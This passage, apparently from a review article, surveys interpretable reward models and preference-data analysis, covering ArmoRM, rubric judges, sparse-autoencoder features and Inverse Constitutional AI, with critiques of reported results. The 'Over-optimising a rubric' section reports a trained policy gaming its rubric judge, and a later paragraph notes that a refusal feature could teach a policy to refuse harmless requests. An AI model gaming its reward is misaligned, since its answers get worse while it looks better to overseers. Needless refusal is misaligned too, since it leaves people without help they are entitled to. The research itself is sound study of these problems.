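- **Length correction.** Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each. The researchers chose each multiple so that, on a reference dataset, the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity.
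- **Gating.** A small network reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none negative, that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings.

Suppose a response gets only two ratings, 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. If the prompt is about explosives and the gating network puts 80% of the weight on safety, the score is 0.34. If the prompt is about algebra and safety gets 10%, the same ratings give 0.83.

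The language model inside ArmoRM came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and the researchers didn't change it while training the new parts. The table compares the two reward models on RewardBench.

| Section | Ordinary reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| Older test sets | 74.9% | 74.3% |
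| Overall | 83.6% | 89.0% |

Wang and colleagues credit the design for the gain of 5.4 points. But ArmoRM also learned from hundreds of thousands of ratings and about a million comparisons, including data on mathematics and code, and the ordinary model didn't get that extra training. The big gains were on reasoning and trick questions, and ArmoRM did slightly worse on the older test sets, which consist largely of human preferences. The experiment shows that a reward model can have an interpretable top layer without losing accuracy on RewardBench, but not that named criteria predict people's choices better than a black box given the same data.

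Because ArmoRM keeps the language model frozen, all the information it needed for its higher score must already have been in the ordinary model's representation, but the ordinary model's last layer did not use it.

How much a reader learns from ArmoRM is debatable. The weights are visible for each prompt, but a network with three hidden layers sets them. The 19 criteria include near-duplicates, such as two kinds of helpfulness from different datasets, which makes the weights harder to interpret. The paper also did not test whether the predicted ratings were right.

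### Concept bottlenecks and the cost of labels

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, raise several of these objections to ArmoRM and propose a concept bottleneck model instead, in which the prediction has to pass through a set of named concepts. Their ten concepts, which include helpfulness and readability, have the same definitions across the whole dataset. One network predicts each response's concept scores and their uncertainty, and another uses the prompt to set the weight of each concept.

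Ten concept labels for every comparison would be expensive, so the paper concentrates on choosing which ones to buy. At each round, the method picks the combinations of comparison and concept with the highest expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the individual predictions.

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make every gain negative or zero.) The individual predictions come from different plausible versions of the model. Suppose one version gives a 90% chance that the first response is more honest, and another gives 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each version alone has 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because a label would help show which version is right. If both versions give 50%, the gain is zero, because their predictions are the same and a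 label would do little to improve the model.

In experiments on UltraFeedback, this rule improved the accuracy of concept predictions faster than picking labels at random. Picking the concepts with the most variable predictions brought no clear benefit, which makes sense if much of that variability was inherent randomness. Accuracy on overall preferences was about the same with every rule.

These results don't measure how much accuracy a reward model loses by being interpretable. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers computed each preference label as a weighted sum of them, so a model that adds up concepts already matched the way the preference labels were made. The researchers also didn't compare it with a black-box model. When they switched to a newer language model that had probably seen UltraFeedback in training, the extra concept labels no longer helped.

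### Four extra features and a suspicious gain

*Preference learning in shades of gray*, the study that explained reward models with SHAP and LIME, kept the black-box text model but added four named inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how similar it was to the prompt. Pairwise accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data rose by 7 to 11 points for each of the ten language models tested. The table shows the best of the ten models.

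| Inputs | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four | 83% |

These gains are surprisingly large. The four features are calculated from text that the text model already receives, and they barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. About 72% to 73% of each group count as refusals, and similarity to the prompt is almost identical in the two groups. The features may help in combination, as the paper suggests, but that would not explain why toxicity alone added 6 points when nearly all responses in both groups had toxicity scores close to zero.

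The label ceiling is another reason to doubt the 83% result. If two crowdworkers agree about as often as a researcher and a crowdworker did, 63% of the time, the ceiling is at most 75.5%. Crowdworkers may agree with one another more than with researchers, so 83% isn't impossible, but a result so far above the likely ceiling should be checked for leaks between the labels and the inputs. The best model was built from one whose training data already included this collection, according to Go and colleagues, who used the same model as a reference. That would also have helped the text-only version, so it can't explain the gain by itself.

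Even if the result holds up, the combined model isn't interpretable, because its score depends on the text network as well as the four features.

### One judge, with and without criteria

Generative judges make it easier to isolate the effect of criteria, because the same model can judge the same pairs with and without them. *SESSE* makes this comparison on RewardBench. A judge first gives overall verdicts on 1,985 pairs. It then writes questions aimed at the pairs it got wrong, and the method sorts the questions into 25 themes. For a new pair, the judge picks the themes that apply and answers each question with A, B or "not applicable", and the majority decides the verdict. The criteria come from the judge's errors instead of a person's list, but they are in plain words and stay the same throughout the test.

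| Judge | Overall verdict | Votes on criteria | Share of signal recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 82% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 97% |

The figures again leave out tied pairs. Voting on criteria lowered accuracy for all three judges, even though the criteria had the advantage of drawing on nearly 2,000 labelled pairs that the overall verdicts didn't use. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is small enough to be due to chance.

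The averages hide large gains and losses. On one set of dangerous requests, explicit criteria about refusing raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 75.9% to 91.5%. On harmless requests that merely sound alarming, accuracy fell by more than a quarter because the judge applied safety criteria where they didn't belong.

Another drawback is that evaluating a single pair with ten questions per theme takes about 282 calls to the language model instead of one. The strongest judge, however, reached its best accuracy with only two questions per theme.

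### Rubrics written for each prompt

A fixed list of criteria has to cover everything from poems to tax advice. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 instead uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form in which each criterion has a weight, a judge decides whether the response meets it, and the reward is the weighted total. Rubrics are attractive for training because the policy gets credit for each criterion its response meets. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that an accurate but clumsy response may lose an overall comparison, and the label then doesn't show that its accuracy was worth keeping.

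In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) provide the best-controlled evidence on accuracy. They trained judges from two language models on 5,000 comparisons each, then tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric written by the language model it was trained from, and with a rubric written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Judge | Tulu, RewardBench | Tulu, RM-Bench | Qwen, RewardBench | Qwen, RM-Bench |
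|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 73.7% | 64.9% | 89.8% | 81.3% |
| Self-written rubric | 70.8% | 64.2% | 90.8% | 81.3% |
| Larger model's rubric | 84.9% | 77.7% | 91.3% | 84.6% |
| C2 | 77.2% | 65.6% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Self-written rubrics made little difference or did harm. The larger model's rubrics helped, and they helped Tulu a great deal. In C2's own setup, though, the rubric writer is given both responses, so a larger model can write criteria that reflect which one it prefers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's own judgement of the responses.

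C2, the method in the last row, tries many rubrics for each training pair and finds which ones push the judge towards or away from the right answer. One model learns to write helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to recognise and ignore misleading ones. C2 was trained on the same plain comparisons as the judge without rubrics and beat it on all four measures.

A bad rubric may make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. On 300 hard pairs, Qwen's accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had graded as good, and 49.3% with ones it had graded as poor. GPT-5 knew which response had been chosen and graded rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the two responses, so the grading method itself explains some of the gap. The results still show that Qwen follows the rubric it is given.

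People still write better criteria than models do. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs, and annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no checks for each prompt without seeing the responses. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy, and the same kind of judge scored about 27 points higher with the human-written ones. The models could check a requirement once they had it, but their own rubrics often missed unstated requirements, such as rest stops in a walking tour for elderly people.

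ArmoRM scored 50.3% on these pairs, and two ordinary reward models scored 47%. The researchers deliberately kept pairs in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so the benchmark measures how often a model prefers the better response despite those features. A model that scores near 50% here may still do well on ordinary pairs.

### Where rubrics help

Rubrics seem to help most when the prompt contains requirements that a judge can check one by one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on ten sets of pairs, with and without rubrics from GPT-4.1 Mini. The rubrics raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%. Almost half of that gain came from the precise-instructions part of RewardBench 2, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy on human preferences from HelpSteer3 rose from 70.3% to 71.4%, and accuracy on RewardBench's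 easy chat pairs fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) found the same split by another method. On instruction-following prompts, rubrics that included none of an expert's criteria picked the preferred response 37.0% of the time, with ties counted as errors, while rubrics that included three picked it 72.0% of the time. On chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many of the expert's criteria the rubric included. Either the experts' lists leave out what people respond to in conversation, or people choose on an overall impression that a checklist doesn't capture.

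Liu and colleagues trained their own rubric-based judge, keeping only rubrics that lead to the labelled choice. With 8 billion parameters, it averaged 70.1% on the ten sets, compared with 61.7% for the best judge of similar size and 57.7% for its own base model using rubrics without the training. They don't report results for a judge trained from that base model on the same pairs without rubrics. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports 90.7% on RewardBench 2, against 84.1% for the best scalar model. But its judge has 235 billion parameters and the scalar model, from Skywork, has 8 billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rubrics.

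### Over-optimising a rubric

Training on a readable reward can still make a policy's answers worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained policies on rubric rewards and then checked their medical answers against separate criteria from physicians. According to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an independent judge, the trained policy covered 5.5 points more of the rubric than the untrained one but did 28.1 points worse on the physicians' criteria. A judge from the same family as the training judge gave more favorable scores, with coverage up 17.7 points and performance on the physicians' criteria down only 8.2.

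The gap between the two judges widened during training. Before training, the related judge passed and DeepSeek failed 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria checked. Afterwards, that share was between 44% and 46% in three runs. The policy had become better at producing answers that one kind of judge accepts. Reading the rubric wouldn't have revealed this, because the weakness was in the model that decided whether each criterion was met.

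## Comparing models whose criteria are discovered from the data

A hand-written list of criteria contains only what its writers thought of. Most people would include helpfulness and accuracy, but hardly anyone would add "emphasises environmental sustainability", even though responses with that feature win about 34 percentage points less often in the Community Alignment dataset. Movva and colleagues found this with the method from *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which looks across the comparisons for consistent differences between the two responses. Other researchers have a language model read examples and propose criteria. Both approaches can find preferences that nobody expected, but someone then has to check that each criterion means what its name suggests.

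### From a long list of numbers to a few features

Each of the numbers in a text embedding plays a part in many meanings, so reading them one by one tells a person little. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites such a list of numbers as a set of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. Its encoder turns the input x into features z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

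z = TopK( W(x − b) )

x̂ = Vz + b

TopK keeps the K strongest features and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, V and b to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. With so few features available, the network does best if each one captures a recurring pattern in the data, and people can often name such patterns.

Movva and colleagues subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train the autoencoder on the difference. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's sign shows which response has more of the quality it represents. For example, if a feature represents refusing the request, a positive value means that response A refuses more than response B.

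To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for that feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then reads 300 other pairs and judges which response fits the description better. The team defines a feature's fidelity as the correlation between these judgments and the feature's values, and drops features whose fidelity is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder's features with the 32 directions along which the embeddings varied most, only 4.9 passed.

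The final step is a regression on the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count ).

The word-count term keeps the effect of length from being attributed to a feature. The team fits a separate regression for each feature and converts β into a change in win rate, which is easier to interpret.

### What the labels reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems. The table shows some of the features they found in five of the datasets.

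| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | gives practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
| Anthropic | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic | deflects or expresses uncertainty | −14 |
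| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Most refusals on Chatbot Arena were correct responses to toxic requests, and the competing response often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe response. Anthropic's labellers tended to choose the refusal, so training a reward model on both datasets gives it contradictory examples. Flippant jokes also raise a response's win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in Anthropic's data.

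Three-quarters of the Community Alignment labellers place themselves in the centre or on the left, so the sustainability result probably doesn't reflect a political preference. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. A reward model trained on these labels might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant.

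The first two steps don't use the labels, so someone collecting preference data can check how the responses differ before paying for labels. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, labellers were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question, while Community Alignment's differed more in content.

### How much of the reward model's signal the features keep

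The features capture 67% of a trained reward model's signal on average across five datasets, with a range of 30% to 93%. The next table gives each predictor's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, where guessing gives 0.5. The reward model is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B.

| Dataset | Named features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share recovered by features |
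|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On Anthropic's data, the features score 0.202 lower than the reward model. Most of that gap is present before the autoencoder simplifies the embedding, since the full embedding already scores 0.142 lower. A better embedding would therefore probably help more than a longer list of features. Increasing the number of features from 32 to as many as 128 did not improve the predictions.

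The 93% on Chatbot Arena is impressive only if the black-box model is strong, and this one barely beats a linear formula applied to the embedding. A larger version with 8 billion parameters did no better on most of the datasets, but Arena's own reward model has 32 billion and was trained on millions of votes. The features might recover a smaller share of that model's signal.

### Correcting labels and fitting individuals

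Once developers can name a feature, they can decide whether reward models should keep learning it. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 Arena comparisons with the largest values of the refusal feature and flipped their labels, so that the refusal became the chosen response. A reward model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. After the flips, the same kind of model scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on the other parts stayed within the margin of error.

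This 37-point gain undoes much of the damage from the votes, but it doesn't make the reward model safe. ArmoRM, for example, scores 82.2% on the same part of the benchmark. The team also didn't train a policy with the corrected model. Still, the experiment shows how pairwise accuracy on the original labels would mislead a developer. A model that has learned to favour these refusals should match fewer of the original votes on such pairs, so its accuracy on held-out Arena votes would fall even though the model had improved.

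The features also show where people differ. In Community Alignment, labellers disagreed most about whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. The researchers gave each labeller a personal weight for this feature and estimated that the weights follow a bell curve with an average of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Most people therefore prefer lists, but about 18% prefer paragraphs.

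Learning this one weight from up to 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC on their other conversations by as much as 1.1 points. The gain is small, partly because the team deliberately personalised nothing else. A black-box model fitted to each user might predict choices more accurately, but it could also learn to favour answers that match each user's politics. With named features, a developer can let people choose the format of an answer while keeping its treatment of politics the same for everyone.

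### Sparse features inside the reward model

*What's In My Human Feedback?* explains a dataset and leaves the reward model alone. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the features inside the model instead. They call the result SARM. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million passages of ordinary web text. They then removed the layers above it, froze the encoder and trained the lower layers on 80,000 comparisons. The score is a weighted sum of the features:

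score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

Unlike ArmoRM, a model whose criteria are discovered from the data doesn't need training responses rated on separate criteria. GPT-4o names the features afterwards, based on passages that activate them. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and one with a negative weight responds to advice on theft and hacking.

The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for a given response. To explain a whole score, a reader may therefore have to add up 192 terms, many without a clear name. The reader can inspect the arithmetic, but it is much harder to understand than a formula with four active features.

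The table compares SARM with other models on RewardBench 2. The last column averages the five parts other than Ties.

| Model | Size | Overall | Without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 4.3 billion | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | not public | 72.3% | 69.7% |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 70 billion | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 7.5 billion | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5% | 66.5% |

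SARM scores highest in this group with a small model, although a newer Skywork model that the paper leaves out scores 84.1%. The closest comparison is with Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, whose developers also assembled the comparisons used to train SARM. SARM leads it by 1.8 points, but by only 0.7 points without Ties, which has just 102 items. The result suggests that sparse features do little harm to accuracy, but it is weak evidence that they improve it.

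A better baseline would be the same lower half of Llama with an ordinary scoring layer. In the closest test, the team replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, and the score fell to 68.4%. The drop shows that training the encoder first helps, but not how well the model would do without the extra layer.

Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting the model by hand, multiplying the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores for the safe responses in RewardBench 2 rose, while other scores hardly moved. Under the formula, a response without the feature keeps its score, so the small change in other scores shows that the feature was active mostly in safe responses. A feature that only detected refusals would give much the same result, and raising its weight could teach a policy to refuse harmless requests too.

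Two related methods need less training. *SparseRM* (2025) picks out the features related to preference and trains a single scoring layer on them. *SteerRM* (2026) works on an existing reward model. It compares responses written in different formats to find the features that vary with format, then suppresses those features whenever the model scores a response.

### Principles that a language model can apply

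A language model can also propose criteria directly. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of comparisons into a short list of written principles, which they call a constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which developers write the principles and a language model uses them to judge responses. The inverse method has five steps:

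1. A language model reads each comparison and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the comparisons, voting for one response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The method keeps the principles with the most correct votes after subtracting the wrong ones.

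To test the list, a language model labels other comparisons using only the principles. If it can reproduce the human labels, the principles have captured something about them. The fourth and fifth steps are essential. On 30 artificial comparisons built from rules such as "prefer cats over dogs", the model's labels were 86.7% correct with the full method and 51.7% correct when the team picked principles at random instead of testing them.

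The test has a weakness with real preferences, because a language model already knows roughly what people like. Findeis and colleagues used 65 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments, to write the principles and another 65 to test them. They then repeated the experiment with every label flipped.

| Judge | Original labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without principles | 72.6% | 26.9% |
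| GPT-4o with principles | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| Reward model tuned on the same comparisons | 69.2% | 38.5% |

On the original labels, GPT-4o did slightly better without the principles, so its 68.5% accuracy with them is weak evidence that they explain the choices. The flipped labels are a better test, because GPT-4o could match them only by following principles it would normally reject. Matching them still doesn't show that each principle is right. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few perverse principles may lead the model to choose the response it would normally consider worse, even where no principle applies. The tuned reward model is small and was trained on only 65 comparisons, so the table doesn't show how the method would compare with a well-trained black-box model.

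The principles are useful for finding biases. The team hand-picked suspicious principles and tested them on about 13,000 comparisons. Selecting the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly all the Chatbot Arena votes and matched 57.1% of those it applied to. Selecting the response that puts neutrality ahead of information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena.

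Movva and colleagues compared the top ten criteria from each method on five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of the 50 sparse features were significantly related to the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 written principles. The principles tended to be broader and did not reflect the Arena voters' dislike of refusals or their liking for heavy formatting. However, Findeis and colleagues had found a preference for numbered lists on Chatbot Arena when they tested 400 candidates instead of ten, so some of the difference may come from how many principles each team kept.

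### Discovered features against hand-written criteria

*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon et al., 2025) provides the most direct comparison with a hand-written list. GPT-4o proposed features by comparing each text with five others. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then selected the features that most helped it predict the wording of the texts. The team used 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset, so the selection favored features that describe good responses, whether or not they separate good responses from bad ones.

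The researchers then applied the compositional method of Go and colleagues to these features, using GPT-4 for the ratings, and compared the results with those for the original study's 14 features. Best-of-n win rates come from GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons of each model's pick with a random response.

| Features | Accuracy, Anthropic | Accuracy, SHP | Win rate, Anthropic | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
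| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 discovered | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 discovered | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 discovered | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

With 14 features each, the hand-written list is 3.4 points more accurate than the discovered list on Anthropic's data and about equal on SHP, the collection of replies to online posts. Increasing the discovered list to 50 features closes most of the gap on Anthropic's data and makes it 2 points more accurate than the hand-written list on SHP. Discovery therefore replaces the work of writing criteria with little loss of accuracy, but the reader gets a longer list.

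Higher accuracy didn't always come with a higher win rate. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 discovered features raised accuracy by 2.1 points but lowered the win rate by 13.5 points. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that models with more features can fit noise in SHP's labels. GPT-4 Turbo may also judge replies by different criteria from the people who voted on them, so the lower win rate doesn't prove that the chosen replies were worse.

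### Letting people correct the model

The methods described so far use people's choices without asking people what they meant by them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show people what a model has inferred from a choice and let them correct it. First, a language model gives reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses these reasons into a few dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. It then compares options on each dimension, and a regression finds the direction in the embedding that best matches the comparisons for that dimension. A person's preference model needs only one weight per dimension, so a few choices can be enough to fit it.

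The team ran two pre-registered experiments, publishing their hypotheses in advance. In one, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose between films. Both used ten dimensions. A third of the participants only made choices. The rest also saw statements such as "You prioritize moral integrity" after each choice, and could either remove the ones they disagreed with or change their strength on a five-step scale.

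| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding removals | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding changes of strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

These are gains in accuracy on choices not used for fitting. The first row has a weak baseline, because random directions in an embedding rarely correspond to anything people care about. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried the ten directions along which the options varied most. The discovered dimensions did better than these on dilemmas and about as well on films. For films, the advantage over random directions may therefore have little to do with meaning, but using readable dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

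The rows for edits show how much the edits add to the discovered dimensions. Three of the four gains are statistically significant. The exception is removing statements about films, which did not make the model more accurate, although participants clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes. This suggests that people can prefer one explanation of their choices over another even when it predicts those choices no better.

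Neither experiment involved chatbot answers. The team did derive 15 dimensions for language-model responses, including conciseness, structure and depth, but these covered only 6.2% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. The 15 best directions would have covered about 43%. These percentages don't measure how much of people's preferences the dimensions explain. The calculation pairs responses at random from the whole collection, so much of the variance may come from differences in subject, which don't arise when someone compares two answers to the same prompt.

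### Whether the names fit

A feature's weight applies to a pattern of numbers, but the reader sees only the feature's name, and some of SARM's names describe their features loosely. GPT-4o labelled one feature as ethical considerations, but the passages that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, labelled derogatory and offensive, is also active on advice about living frugally and using aliases. The paper's examples come from the passages GPT-4o used to write the names, so they don't test whether a name predicts which new passages will activate the feature.

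Movva and colleagues did run that test, but it is lenient. With 32 features and 300 pairs, a name can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in its feature. The average fidelity was 0.33, or about 11% of the variation. The true fit may be better, because GPT-5-mini could answer only "A", "B" or "neither" and sometimes made mistakes.

Other checks are more encouraging. When Community Alignment labellers explained a choice, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for inactive features. Three outside researchers judged 47 of the most predictive features and, by majority, found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

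A more reliable approach, once a feature has a name, is to have a judge label new comparisons using only the description, then use those labels in the regression instead of the original feature. Movva and colleagues did this to compare preferences across datasets. The win rates then correspond to the description the reader sees, provided the judge applies it correctly.

### Whether a predictive feature causes the choice

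Suppose that people care only whether an answer is careful, and choose the careful one 80% of the time. Careful answers use lists 70% of the time and careless ones 30%. When a careful answer meets a careless one and only one of them has a list, the careful answer has it in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of cases. The answer with the list therefore wins

0.845 × 0.8 + 0.155 × 0.2 = 71%

of the time, although nobody in this example cares about lists.

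Movva and colleagues hold length constant but usually test features one at a time, so a feature can get credit for the effects of others that accompany it. They checked one important case more closely and found that Arena voters' preference for sexual content remained after controlling for refusals, and after removing every comparison containing a refusal. Findeis and colleagues have a similar problem, since quite different lists of principles can reproduce the same labels equally well.

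A reward model can learn to favour lists whether people chose answers for their lists or for something else that tends to accompany them. A correlation between lists and human choices is therefore enough to warn a developer about what the model may learn, but not enough to conclude that users want more lists. To test that, a researcher would have to add a list to some answers, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and ask people to choose again.

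### What the features leave out

The remaining signal may include things a developer would want to keep. Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason Movva and colleagues removed questions with a right answer. Their features also ignore the prompt, so they don't show whether a refusal was necessary. Letting the embeddings of the prompt and response interact raised the AUC on Anthropic's data from 0.647 to 0.674, about a fifth of the way to the reward model's 0.789.

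Some of the remainder may also be bias that can't be described briefly, or a preference too rare to be listed. By default, Findeis and colleagues discard any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of comparisons, and Bravansky and colleagues discard features found in fewer than 5% of texts. The Arena feature for avoiding sexual content occurs in 9% of comparisons, so a 10% cutoff could remove it. Findeis and colleagues therefore warn that a list without harmful principles does not show that the data are free of harmful biases.
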